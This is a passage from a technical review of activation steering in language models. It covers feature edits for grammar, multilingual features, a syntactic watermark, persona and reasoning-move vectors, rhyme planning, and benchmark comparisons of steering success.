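| Gemma-2-2B | 0.47 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

In all three models, nearly every influential feature on the nouns marked the plural. The singular seems to be the default, which the model uses when no plural feature is present. There may therefore be no "singular" direction to add, and getting a singular verb may require removing the plural feature. Removing it worked better than adding it in Pythia and Gemma, but adding it worked better in Llama, so the default does not determine which edit will be stronger.

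Some of the features carry meaning as well as number. In Pythia, one plural feature activates most strongly on words for people, such as "workers" and "voters", and another on words for objects, such as "lamps" and "buckets". Adding either feature to make a text plural could also change the text's topic.

Solinsky and Pakhomov also found a feature in Pythia that reliably produced plural verbs when set to a high value at the end of a prompt. In ordinary use, however, the model did not rely on that feature when a relative clause separated the subject from its verb. A feature can therefore steer a grammatical form even if the model does not normally use it to produce that form.

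One of their edits improves Pythia's subject-verb agreement. After "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular to agree with "mother", but Pythia copies a plural feature from "boys" onto the later words, which interferes with agreement. Removing that feature from "mother" made the model favour singular verbs more strongly.

The other edits mostly produce grammatical errors by design, since the prompt still contains "man" when the model writes "are". They control agreement, but they are little evidence of whether one could make a model write about several men instead of one. The test also covers only the next word and leaves out verbs that the model splits into several tokens, such as "upholds". Solinsky and Pakhomov do not yet know how to extend their method to these verbs.

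### One feature for several languages

A feature in Pythia that favours plural verbs in English also favours French "sont" and Portuguese "são", which both mean "are". In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann and colleagues looked for features shared across 23 languages in Llama-3-8B and in Aya-23-8B, a model built to be multilingual. They trained one probe for each grammatical concept in each language, then listed the 32 features that most influenced each probe. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One of them was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

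Switching off every feature shared by at least two languages lowered the average performance of Llama's probes to 61 percent, close to chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64 percent. The probes thus depend mainly on a small set of features that many languages share, even though more than 90 percent of Llama's training text was English.

To test writing as well as reading, the researchers had Llama translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they held a single feature for tense, number or gender at a high or low value. In each setting, they counted how many of 64 translations changed to the other form. Changing one feature was often enough to switch the form, for example from a feminine pronoun to a masculine one, but for some concepts it often failed. They had to tune the values separately for each concept and language,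 and extreme values made the model repeat a token endlessly.

Brinkmann and colleagues report that edits to one concept very rarely affected another, whereas Klerings and colleagues found that tense and aspect often changed together. The findings differ partly because Brinkmann and colleagues count toward their result every translation in which the other probes' labels stayed the same, even if the edit did nothing. Translation, like copying, also fixes the content, which leaves less room for side effects.

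Some features with a large influence on a probe had less influence on what the model wrote, although this was not measured systematically. Features also overlap where languages express two grammatical concepts in one word or ending. Masculine gender and singular number shared 41 percent of their multilingual features, compared with 14 percent for the average pair of concepts. French "il" is both masculine and singular, so it may be hard to edit one without changing the other.

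### Voice and clause order as a hidden mark

The widest range of grammatical targets comes from work on watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify a text as the output of a particular model. Most watermarks make the model favour certain words. *SLAM* (Harel-Canada and Sahai, 2026) instead steers Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters towards certain grammatical constructions. Someone with the secret key can then look for traces of those constructions.

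The directions come from 46,579 pairs of sentences that differ in one of 104 phenomena, such as voice (active or passive), tense, or the position of a phrase. Ninety of the phenomena come from *LinguaLens*. For the other fourteen, including the passive and the cleft, a language model wrote the pairs, and a program that analyses meaning checked that the two sentences in each pair had the same meaning. The paper also describes a cap of 200 pairs per phenomenon, which would allow at most 20,800 pairs, so it is unclear how many were used.

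To choose features from a sparse autoencoder, Harel-Canada and Sahai multiply three quantities:

$$\text{score} = |\Delta\mu| \times \text{purity} \times \text{consistency}$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the average difference in the feature's activation between the two sentences of a pair, and purity is the share of pairs in which the sentence with the construction activates the feature more. Consistency is the average difference divided by its standard deviation across five subjects: finance, biology, sports, fiction and news.

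Suppose one feature differs by 1 in finance and by 0 in the other four subjects, while another differs by 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Both average 0.2, but the first has a consistency of 0.5 and the second about 3.2. The first is probably a finance feature, and its low consistency excludes it. Only 2 to 4 percent of the candidate features passed all the filters.

The next step combines features into directions. For each phenomenon, the researchers build a matrix $D$ with one row per pair and one column per feature, which holds the differences in activation. Singular value decomposition rewrites it as

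$$D = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are patterns of features at right angles to each other, ordered by how much of the differences they account for. For example, suppose one passive pair differs only in a feature for participles, by 2, and another differs only in a feature for the word "by", by 1. A difference of means gives the single mixed vector (1, 0.5), while the decomposition gives two separate patterns, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Harel-Canada and Sahai keep the first ten patterns, set their negative entries to zero, and convert each into a direction in the residual stream. Keeping several patterns mattered more in the larger model, where a construction was spread over 5 to 15 weak features. Detection in that model reached only 90 percent with one pattern per phenomenon.

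For each text, the key selects seven features, and the model adds their directions at the layers where they scored well. Prefixes and suffixes scored best in early layers, up to layer 7 in the smaller model and layer 8 in the larger. Sentence patterns and tense tended to score best later, at layers 13 and 14 in the smaller model and between 9 and 22 in the larger. The search covered only layers 2 to 14 in the smaller model and 2 to 22 in the larger, so the best layers for syntax may be deeper than those tested.

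Marking the texts lowered their quality only slightly at the chosen strengths. A model trained to rate text scored the marked texts 1.3 points lower than unmarked ones for the smaller Gemma and 1.9 points lower for the larger. With three watermarks that favour certain words, scores fell by 7.5 to 11.5 points. Grammatical errors stayed at about the normal rate in the smaller model and rose slightly in the larger. However, the marked texts were only about three quarters as long as unmarked ones, and no human readers compared them. Raising the strength from 3 to 20 in the smaller model increased the loss to 14.8 points. When the researchers applied the same directions to versions of Gemma trained to follow instructions, the loss was about 4 points.

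### Does finding the mark show that the construction appeared?

The detector feeds the finished text to the unedited model and averages how far the hidden states point along each direction. It compares this average, $\bar{p}_j$, with the mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for unmarked texts:

$$z_j = \frac{\bar{p}_j - m_j}{\sigma_j/\sqrt{T}}$$

$T$ is the number of tokens. The detector drops the directions with low values, combines the others into a single score, and classifies the text as marked if the score exceeds a threshold. It identified all 100 marked texts from each model, at a threshold that should flag about 2.3 percent of unmarked texts. The detection rate is this high partly because the generator writes up to four versions of each text and keeps the first that passes.

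This is good evidence that the edit left a mark in the text. The detector uses only the words, and when Harel-Canada and Sahai steered with random directions instead, it found the mark in only 16 percent of the smaller model's texts and 1 percent of the larger model's.

A higher combined score is poor evidence that the text contains more passives or clefts. Anything that shifts the hidden states along the same directions will raise the score, including a change of register or heavier use of a few function words. The combined score also does not show which of the seven features contributed. Some may have nothing to do with syntax, since the 104 phenomena include metaphor, politeness and words such as "however". In Gangloff's experiments with mathematical concepts, a similar measurement rose a great deal while the text showed almost no change that a reader would notice. Harel-Canada and Sahai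 do not report how many of these constructions appear in the output. A test could steer with the passive direction alone, count the passive clauses with a parser, and compare the result with unsteered text of the same length.

They argue that their method preserves quality because it changes syntactic form and leaves word choice free. But form and word choice are not so separate. A passive needs a form of "be" or "get" and a participle, so the model can produce one only if the edit makes those words more likely. The small measured loss in quality does not establish that the edit acts on structure rather than on words.

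### Whole sentence structures

Researchers have controlled entire parse trees by sampling many continuations and favouring those that fit, but none of these experiments with hidden states shows the same control over a sentence as the model writes it. The passive illustrates the difficulty. To write "The mouse was chased by the cat" instead of "The cat chased the mouse", the model has to begin with the mouse, so an edit just before the verb, which works well for tense, would come too late. After "The cat", a push towards the passive might produce "The cat was chased", which is passive but makes the cat the animal being chased.

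An edit that steers towards the passive would have to act before the first noun, and its effect would have to last until the verb. Editing at every step would make the effect last but could disrupt the sentence, as the past-tense vector did. A convincing test would give the model a fixed event to describe, steer it towards the passive, and check that the sentence is passive and still correctly states who did what to whom. The same test could cover clefts, the number of clauses, and whether a clause such as "because the room was warm" comes before or after the main clause.

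Klerings and colleagues also did not test steering tense and aspect together, so it is unknown whether adding two vectors would turn "drives" into "had been driving". Their sentences contain one verb phrase each, whereas ordinary prose mixes tenses, as in "She said that she will come". Steering constantly towards the past tense could damage such a sentence even while raising the share of past-tense verbs.

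## Steering discourse, reasoning moves and planned text

Pushing hidden representations in the same direction at every word suits a property that a whole response shares, such as a formal tone, but works poorly for producing a passive sentence. Researchers have also steered reasoning moves, such as abandoning an approach, and words that the model writes only at the end of a line. Where these occur in the text matters, so a constant push may suit them less well.

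### Register, style and persona

A persona vector is a difference of means for a character trait, such as sarcasm. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and it is appealing because the user supplies only a written description of the trait. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the same method in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* GPT-5 uses the description to write 100 questions and five pairs of opposing prompts, such as one that asks for sarcasm and one that asks for sincerity. The model being steered then answers every question under every prompt, which gives 500 pairs of answers. Robertson and colleagues average the hidden states over the tokens of each answer and take the difference of means.

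Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so the question's topic mostly cancels out. Robertson and colleagues report that averaging over the answer steers better than reading the last token of the prompt. Ye and colleagues found the opposite, and it is unclear why the results differ.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes other uses for the same vector. Subtracting it can suppress a trait that further training introduced by accident, and measuring how far hidden states point along it can reveal the trait without any steering. Some researchers have made ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality scale, and combined them.

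Users do not always know in advance which property they want to change. *DimSteer* (2026) samples several completions of one prompt, records the model's activations, and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the activations vary most. The user can then steer with these directions. Because no one chose them for a known effect, the paper treats what each direction does as a hypothesis for the user to check.

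An art installation was an unusually long test of steering style. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) steered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model between calm and storm as it continued Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* from its own output. The project's literary artist first rated all 529 paragraphs of the novella on the Beaufort wind scale, from 0 to 12, considering style as well as events. The steering vector is the average hidden state at the end of 74 calm passages minus the average at the end of 117 stormy ones.

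Wei and colleagues compared several ways of making the generated text follow the novella's rises and falls in intensity. Static steering used whichever of eight combinations of layer and strength had come closest to the required intensity in earlier trials. Adaptive steering generated a passage with each of the eight combinations and kept the one whose intensity, as estimated by a probe, was closest to the target. A third method named the wind force in the prompt instead of using a vector.

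| Method | Correlation with the required intensity | Degenerate passages |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 50% |
| Wind force in the prompt | 0.36 | 44% |
| Static steering | 0.80 | 65% |
| Adaptive steering | 0.96 | 58% |

The figure of 0.96 is inflated because the same probe chose the passages and scored them. But the vector did control how stormy the text was. When the artist rated a shuffled sample without knowing the targets, his ratings correlated with the required intensity at 0.88 for adaptive steering and 0.29 for prompting.

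Many of the steered passages were degenerate. Some wandered into another story, repeated a word, or offered the reader a crisis hotline. Half the passages were degenerate even without steering, because a small model was generating text from its own output for hundreds of steps. In runs with the longest context, rejecting candidates that a second probe flagged as degenerate reduced the number of degenerate passages by a factor of two to three, but the correlation with the required intensity fell to 0.79.

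### How one vector can change a whole response

Adding the same vector at every position can produce a global property such as formality because the property accumulates word by word. If the edit raises the chance of a formal word at each position from 5 to 15 percent, a 200-word reply will contain about 30 formal words instead of 10. This requires no coordination between steps.

The text already written adds to the effect, because the model reads it before choosing the next word. Wei and colleagues measured a harmful case, in which 82 percent of the model's continuations were clean after ten clean passages but only 28 percent were clean after ten degenerate ones. A formal opening presumably makes a formal second paragraph more likely in the same way.

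Shuffling a text's sentences is a rough test of whether a property is global or part of the discourse structure. A stormy passage stays stormy in any order, and a sarcastic reply stays mostly sarcastic. But shuffling breaks an argument that states an objection and then answers it, because the argument depends on the order of its sentences and what each one refers to.

The proportion of each kind of event in a story passes the shuffling test, even though events belong to the plot. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to control how many events were social, meaning that they change a relationship between characters. They trained a probe on hidden states at the end of each event to predict whether the next one would be social. They used the probe's weights as a steering vector from the end of the prompt "Write a long story" to the end of the story.

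In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, adding the vector raised the share of social events and subtracting it lowered the share, but only at the two highest of six strengths and with some loss of quality. In a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, the probe predicted the next event about as well, but a pilot with 30 stories per condition showed no comparable control, making this another property that was readable but not steerable. Even for the OLMo model, the measure would not distinguish a story in which two friends quarrel and then make up from one in which they make up and then quarrel.

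### Moves in a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, often at length, before they answer. They may make moves such as expressing doubt, trying an example, or backtracking (abandoning one approach for another). In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for a vector for each of these moves. They used three models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model.

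The researchers collected the models' reasoning on 500 tasks, from logic puzzles to creative problems, and had GPT-4o label the moves. To get a vector for backtracking, they averaged the hidden states over the labelled stretches, up to ten tokens each, plus the token just before each stretch, where the model is about to backtrack. They then subtracted the average over the whole dataset. It is hard to write the same solution with and without a change of approach, so they had no matched pairs to compare, and the vector may also contain whatever else tends to accompany backtracking.

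To choose a layer, they used gradients to estimate how much adding each vector just before the move would change the next-token probabilities. They excluded early layers where the vectors closely resembled the embeddings of particular tokens. The best layer for backtracking was 12 in the 8-billion-parameter model, 17 in the smallest and 29 in the largest.

On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing increased the share of text devoted to each move across the models, and subtracting them reduced it. However, this measure ignores whether a move occurs where it is useful. A model that abandons a correct solution halfway through, or switches repeatedly between approaches, counts as a success for the backtracking vector. The experiment shows that the vectors can control how often the moves occur, which is useful if a model backtracks too often, but it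 doesn't show that they can control where the moves occur.

Another worry is that the vector only makes the model write "wait". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tests this with a vector from a base model, which has had no training in reasoning. The vector produced backtracking when added to the reasoning model made from that base model. Multiplying a vector by the output table shows which tokens it promotes directly, and for this vector they were not typical backtracking words. Vectors from later layers did promote those words but steered less well. The effective vectors therefore seem to act before the model chooses its words. This is the best evidence here that steering a reasoning move can do more than insert a phrase.

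Some later measurements would not show this distinction. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) refines the vector by removing directions that encode the content of the problem, but one of its measures counts reflection keywords, and a vector for "wait" would also change that count. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a direction for commitment to steer the probability of backtracking at a single token. The effect rises sharply in the middle layers and stays nearly constant up to the last ones. Late layers may do well on this measure because steering there only has to raise the score of one suitable word.

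Other work focuses more on whether the moves help. *RealControlBench* (2026) describes two examples, SEAL and RISER. SEAL uses steering vectors to cut redundant reasoning, and it also made answers more accurate. RISER trains a small network to pick and combine reasoning vectors for each problem. The network learns from whether the task succeeds, so it can learn to encourage backtracking only on problems where it helps. RISER still chooses vectors for a whole problem, which is coarser than choosing them for each step.

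### Editing a rhyme before the model reaches it

Rhyming couplets are convenient for studying planned text because the first line restricts the last word of the second. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line ends in a different word and lacks the comparison with "like" that led up to "rabbit".

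That study relied on a few examples from a closed model and on compute-heavy tools, so Maar and colleagues tried steering 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a difference of means. They took 85 first lines ending in one rhyme, such as "-ing", and 85 ending in another, such as "-ight". They subtracted one set's average hidden state from the other's, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added it at one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. They left all later tokens unedited. One couplet about a bird's wing originally ended "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

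In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct one. To test whether steering had also changed the earlier words in the line, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word without steering. For example, "Soaring above bathed in a golden" suggests "light" even without the first line. The model's word fit the target rhyme for steered lines nearly as often as it fit the original rhyme for unsteered lines. A single edit can therefore change several words before the rhyming word appears.

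The effect also shows up in grammar. If a question suggests "eye" as the answer and an edit at the question mark steers the model towards "heart", the article tends to change from "an" to "a" before the model generates the noun.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are more sceptical that models plan rhymes. They hold that planning requires a representation that causes both the later word and a context that makes the word fit. In Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a new one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. Without steering, they rhymed about 60 percent of the time.

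Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, but those words did not clearly lead up to it. With steering still on, the models were about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the steered ones. This test may miss a modest difference between the two, because the edit pushes towards the new rhyme in both cases. Maar and colleagues' test removes both the steering and the first line, so it better isolates the effect of the second line's words. The two studies' edits also differ, and Hanna and Ameisen say their rule for selecting features misses many relevant ones.

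Hanna and Ameisen got better results with shorter plans. Some features in the larger models promote a specific word slightly in advance. Boosting them in simple children's stories sometimes produced a whole fitting phrase, such as "in the night", but few outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and also adapted the context to fit it. The researchers also found features for "accountant" in Qwen-3 that make the model write "an" in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". When they froze all other features, so that the boosted ones could act on the output only directly, the effect on the article was much weaker. This direct effect therefore cannot explain the choice of "an", which depends on further computation inside the model.

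The place where such an edit works varies more between models. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, copied hidden states between couplets with different rhymes, with similar results. In Gemma 3 27B, copying the layer 33 state at the line break produced the other couplet's rhyme in 63 percent of outputs. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, copying the state at the line break had almost no effect at any layer, although probes could detect the coming rhyme in that state.

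*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) also found no effect at line breaks in a Gemma and a Llama model. Its prompts included part of the final line, and edits worked only at the last token before the rhyme. An edit at the line break would therefore fail in most open models, which could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the rhyme cannot be steered in advance.

### Rewriting a description of the hidden state

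Natural Language Autoencoders let a person edit a hidden state by editing text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them in May 2026 and applied them to Anthropic's Claude models. The system has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser $V$, receives one hidden state and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor $R$, receives only the description and has to compute the original hidden state from it. Training minimises the average error:

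$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

Both parts are first trained on text summaries, after which they recover 30 to 40 percent of the variation in hidden states. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, which raises this to 60 to 80 percent.

This objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, and the two parts could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text. The descriptions contain many false details, such as quotations that are not in the prompt, but their general themes are more reliable.

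To edit a hidden state, one takes its description, changes some words, and runs both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results is the direction of the edit:

$$\Delta = R(\text{edited}) - R(\text{original}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

The second equation adds a vector in that direction to the hidden state, with a length proportional to the hidden state's length. This does less harm than replacing the hidden state with an imperfect reconstruction, because errors that appear in both versions cancel.

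Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. In the description at the line break, they changed rabbits, habits and carrots to mice, houses and cheese. After the edit, the model could write "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". When the edit was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but it succeeded only about half the time and produced some odd lines, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Changing the planned word also broke the rhyme, since "mouse" does not rhyme with "grab it".

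It may also have made "mouse" more likely anywhere, which would not require a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for a random odd number but contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description at the end of that line so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward. Adding the resulting vector at that one token made the model give odd numbers much more often, and more often than a random vector did. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" does not obviously favour any number, so the edit probably changed how the model represented the situation.

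Such descriptions can include things that no single contrast between texts captures. Someone might one day edit a description from "will list the benefits" to "will concede a weakness first", but the rhyme and reward edits are too simple to show whether that would work.

### Order, argument and relations between sentences

A constant vector is the same in the first sentence as in the last, so it cannot by itself make a model give a warning first and an explanation afterwards. The model's later layers can respond to the vector differently as the text grows, so a vector that acts like an instruction might still produce that order. But the order would then come from what the model has learned about how such texts are usually arranged, and the person steering would have little control over it.

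Relations between particular sentences are even harder to steer, because one sentence has to depend on the content of another. A vector that promotes "still" might change "The room is too warm" to "The room is still too warm". This produces a contrast only if the previous sentence describes something that should have cooled the room, such as opening a window. Likewise, an answer to an objection has to address the objection the model wrote.

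A brief literature search found no experiment that steers a model towards a chosen relation between two sentences while it writes freely, though two come close. In *Discursive Circuits* (2025), Miao and Kan had GPT-2 choose between two continuations. After "Bob is hungry, so", the right choice is "he goes to the canteen", and after "Bob is hungry, but", it is "the canteen is closed". They ran the model on the sentence with "but" and copied in activations from the sentence with "so". Copying along about 200 of the model's internal connections restored roughly 90 percent of the preference for "he goes to the canteen" that the model normally shows after "so". Connections they found with one scheme for classifying relations also worked for two others, including Rhetorical Structure Theory.

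In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model choose between "able" and "unable" in sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam". Replacing the activations at "so" in early to middle layers with those from the same sentence with "yet" could reverse the choice. The test also includes sentences such as "She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team", so the models could not succeed by always pairing "so" with "able". Bhattacharyya and Wein knew of only one earlier study, by Miao and Kan, that traced discourse relations through a transformer's circuits.

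Both experiments show that a model uses the relation to choose what follows. But the connective is already in the prompt, and replacing the state at "so" with one from a sentence with "yet" is much like changing the word. The models also only picked from two options, so they didn't have to compose the second half of the relation.

Steering the plan of a whole document may be difficult because there is little to edit. *ParaScopes* (2025) decodes the hidden states of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at paragraph breaks. These states contain roughly as much information about the next paragraph's topic as its first five to ten tokens do, but attempts to decode an outline of the longer text produced only weak results. Jung and colleagues could predict the types of at least four upcoming events in a story, but hidden states gave better predictions than the text itself only for the next event.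 Larger models may plan further ahead, as they seem to do with rhymes, and a plan may exist in a form that these methods cannot decode.

The practical way to control order today is therefore to keep the plan outside the model. In *Typhoon*, a program changed the steering from passage to passage, following the artist's ratings, so that the storm broke at the right moment. The same approach could apply a vector for warnings in the first paragraph and one for explanations in the second. This would put the warning before the explanation, but the model itself would still have to connect the explanation to the danger in the warning.

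## Which levels give reliable control

Two large comparisons suggest that hidden-state edits control the tone, stance or persona of a response more reliably than its exact words or formatting. This is surprising, because a word is easier to define and check than a persona, and edits to tense can succeed more than 90% of the time. But the level of a target explains less of the difference than it first appears to, because the word and formatting targets were often rarer and more exact than the abstract ones, and neither comparison treats grammar as a separate level.

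### One protocol for 150 targets

Fan and colleagues used their 1.4 million steered replies to compare success across three groups of 50 targets. For each target they made one vector by difference of means and another by training a probe, both from 50 sample texts with the target and 50 without it. They added each vector at every generated token while the model answered the same 50 prompts, such as a request for a cookie recipe. Their groups only partly match the lexical, syntactic and discourse levels:

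| Group | Typical targets | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Emojis, all capitals, the phrase "in other words", exactly three bullet points | Lexical, plus layout |
| Middle | A warning, a clarifying question, a formal tone, the passive voice | Discourse, apart from the passive |
| High | A lawyer's persona, a case study, a mention of physics | Discourse, apart from mentions of topics |

These are the success rates, where a success shows the target and still answers the prompt coherently:

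| Model | Source of the vector | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Difference of means | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Probe | 6.9% | 13.2% | 12.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference of means | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Probe | 14.7% | 29.8% | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Difference of means | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Probe | 10.4% | 24.5% | 21.8% |

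All six rows have the same ranking. Low-group targets succeeded about half as often as the others, while the middle and high groups were never more than about three points apart. Prompts that already invite the target can't explain the gap, because Fan and colleagues excluded pairs of prompt and target where the model produced the target without steering, such as writing formally when asked to summarise a paper.

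The rates are low for a method people use, probably because they pool every steering strength, including those much too weak or too strong. Fan and colleagues don't say this outright, but they give one rate for each model and type of vector without naming a strength. They tried 45 strengths for differences of means and 18 for probes, and their total number of replies matches 150 × 50 × (45 + 18) × 3 = 1,417,500.

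If the rates are pooled across strengths, they depend more on how many strengths work than on how well the best one works. Suppose an edit towards emojis works on every prompt at only 5 of the 45 strengths, and an edit towards a formal tone works on every prompt at only 13. The pooled rates would be 11 and 29 percent, close to the real figures for Gemma, but both edits would succeed every time once the strength was tuned. The table is therefore good evidence that surface targets are harder to hit without tuning, but weak evidence about how they compare with other targets after tuning.

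The groups also differ in ways other than level. Four of the low-group targets require an exact number of bullet points or sentences, which a constant vector can't enforce by itself. Fan and colleagues knowingly kept some targets that looked impossible so that they could predict failures as well as successes. Only about a dozen of the 50 low-group targets name a particular word or phrase, and some of those also fix its position, for example by requiring a closing sentence that begins "In short".

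Thirteen of the 50 high-group targets require only a mention of something, such as music, finance or a named country, so they are closer to the lexical level than to personas.

### Predicting success from the first few tokens

The range of edit strengths that work varies so much between targets that finding a suitable one usually means generating and judging many complete replies. Fan and colleagues built SteerBoost, which predicts from at most six generated tokens whether an edit will understeer, succeed or oversteer.

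The steered model first writes these tokens. The unedited model then processes the same tokens, so any difference between the two sets of hidden states must come from the edit. SteerBoost compares the states at four token positions and seven layers, from the edited layer to 15 layers later. If $\tilde h$ is the steered state, $h$ the unsteered one and $v$ the steering vector, the two most informative measures are

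$$\cos(\tilde h,\, v) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos(\tilde h - h,\; v)$$

The first measures how closely the steered state points along the vector. The second measures how much of the change still points that way after later layers have processed it. Suppose the edit adds (2, 1, 0). If the difference between the steered and unsteered states a few layers later is (4, 2, 0), its cosine with the vector is 1 and the change has kept its direction. If the difference is (1, −2, 3), the cosine is 0 and none of the change still points along the vector. A large set of decision trees combines these measures with others, including the size of the change and the steering strength.

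Fan and colleagues scored the predictions with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the three outcomes equal weight. For differences of means, SteerBoost scored about 0.8 on new prompts for targets in its training data and about 0.7 on 30 targets that were not in that data. It correctly identified around nine in ten cases of oversteering but misclassified 20 to 37 percent of successes as understeering. Measures from the first two tokens accounted for more than three quarters of the total importance in the decision trees.

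The predictor greatly reduces how much text the model must generate to find a working strength. SteerBoost ranks all the strengths for a prompt, and the model writes full replies at up to 20 of them, stopping at the first success. This achieved about 98 percent of an exhaustive search's success rate with about 11 percent of the generated tokens. The search still needs a judge to recognise success. The published results combine the three groups of targets, so it's unclear how much the predictor helps with surface targets, where working strengths are scarcest.

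### One aim as an intent, a manner and a string

SteerEval, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, allows a tighter comparison because it specifies the same aim at three increasingly narrow levels: an intent, a manner of expressing it, and a specific string. In the personality domain, the intent might be to express autonomy, the manner might be to describe self-directed choices, and the string might be "self-authored". In the sentiment domain, high enthusiasm becomes celebratory emphasis and then the word "hooray". The intents and manners are mostly discourse targets. The third level is mostly lexical, though the instructions for generating its targets also called for some formatting rules, length limits and counts.

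The main benchmark has three domains (language features, personality and sentiment) with eight targets at each step. Each target has 70 pairs of contrasting answers for making a vector and 30 test questions. A language model rewrote the questions so that an ordinary answer would tend to express a neighbouring concept. For example, if the target is pride, a question about how someone achieved success becomes one about the mentors who helped, which invites gratitude instead.

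Another model scored each reply from 0 to 4 for the target, for relevance to the question and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Unlike Fan and colleagues, Xu and colleagues chose a separate strength for each target on a few validation questions. Averaged over the three domains, the scores were:

| Model | Method | Intent | Manner | String |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
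| Gemma-2-9B | Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Trained vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | No steering | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Difference of means | 2.69 | 2.70 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Trained vector (RePS) | 2.79 | 2.74 | 1.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Prompt | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No steering | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
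| Llama-3.1-8B | Difference of means | 2.68 | 2.83 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained vector (RePS) | 2.87 | 2.78 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt | 2.85 | 3.12 | 2.72 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that control often degrades as targets become more specific. With differences of means, specifying the manner as well as the intent lowered the score only slightly on Gemma and not at all on the other two models, but the last step, requiring a string, lowered it almost to the unsteered level.

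The strengths that the search selected help explain these near-zero scores. Across the three models, 56 of the 72 searches for a string target with a difference of means selected a strength of 1, the lowest in the published settings. Probably no strength produced the string on the validation questions, so the search kept the one that did least harm. Most of the test replies therefore came from edits too weak to change much. Stronger edits might not have done better, since Xu and colleagues found that the target score often stayed low even when steering was strong enough to damage the reply.

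Adding a vector can produce many of the strings, but the difference of means doesn't yield a vector that does. RePS, which optimises the vector on preferred and rejected answers, raised the score for strings from 0.09 to 1.92 at the same layer of the same model. The gain was smaller on the other models. RePS also reduced fluency on Gemma, from 3.68 without steering to 2.89 for string targets in the language domain.

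Xu and colleagues also tested a fourth domain, reasoning patterns, with intents such as deducing conclusions from stated premises. Their own averages include this domain, so they are slightly lower than the table's. Differences of means scored only 2.04, 1.93 and 1.50 for these intents on Gemma, Qwen and Llama, while prompts scored between 3.08 and 3.43. A pattern of reasoning is at least as abstract as enthusiasm, so abstraction alone doesn't make a target easy to steer.

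### Traits, characters and famous people

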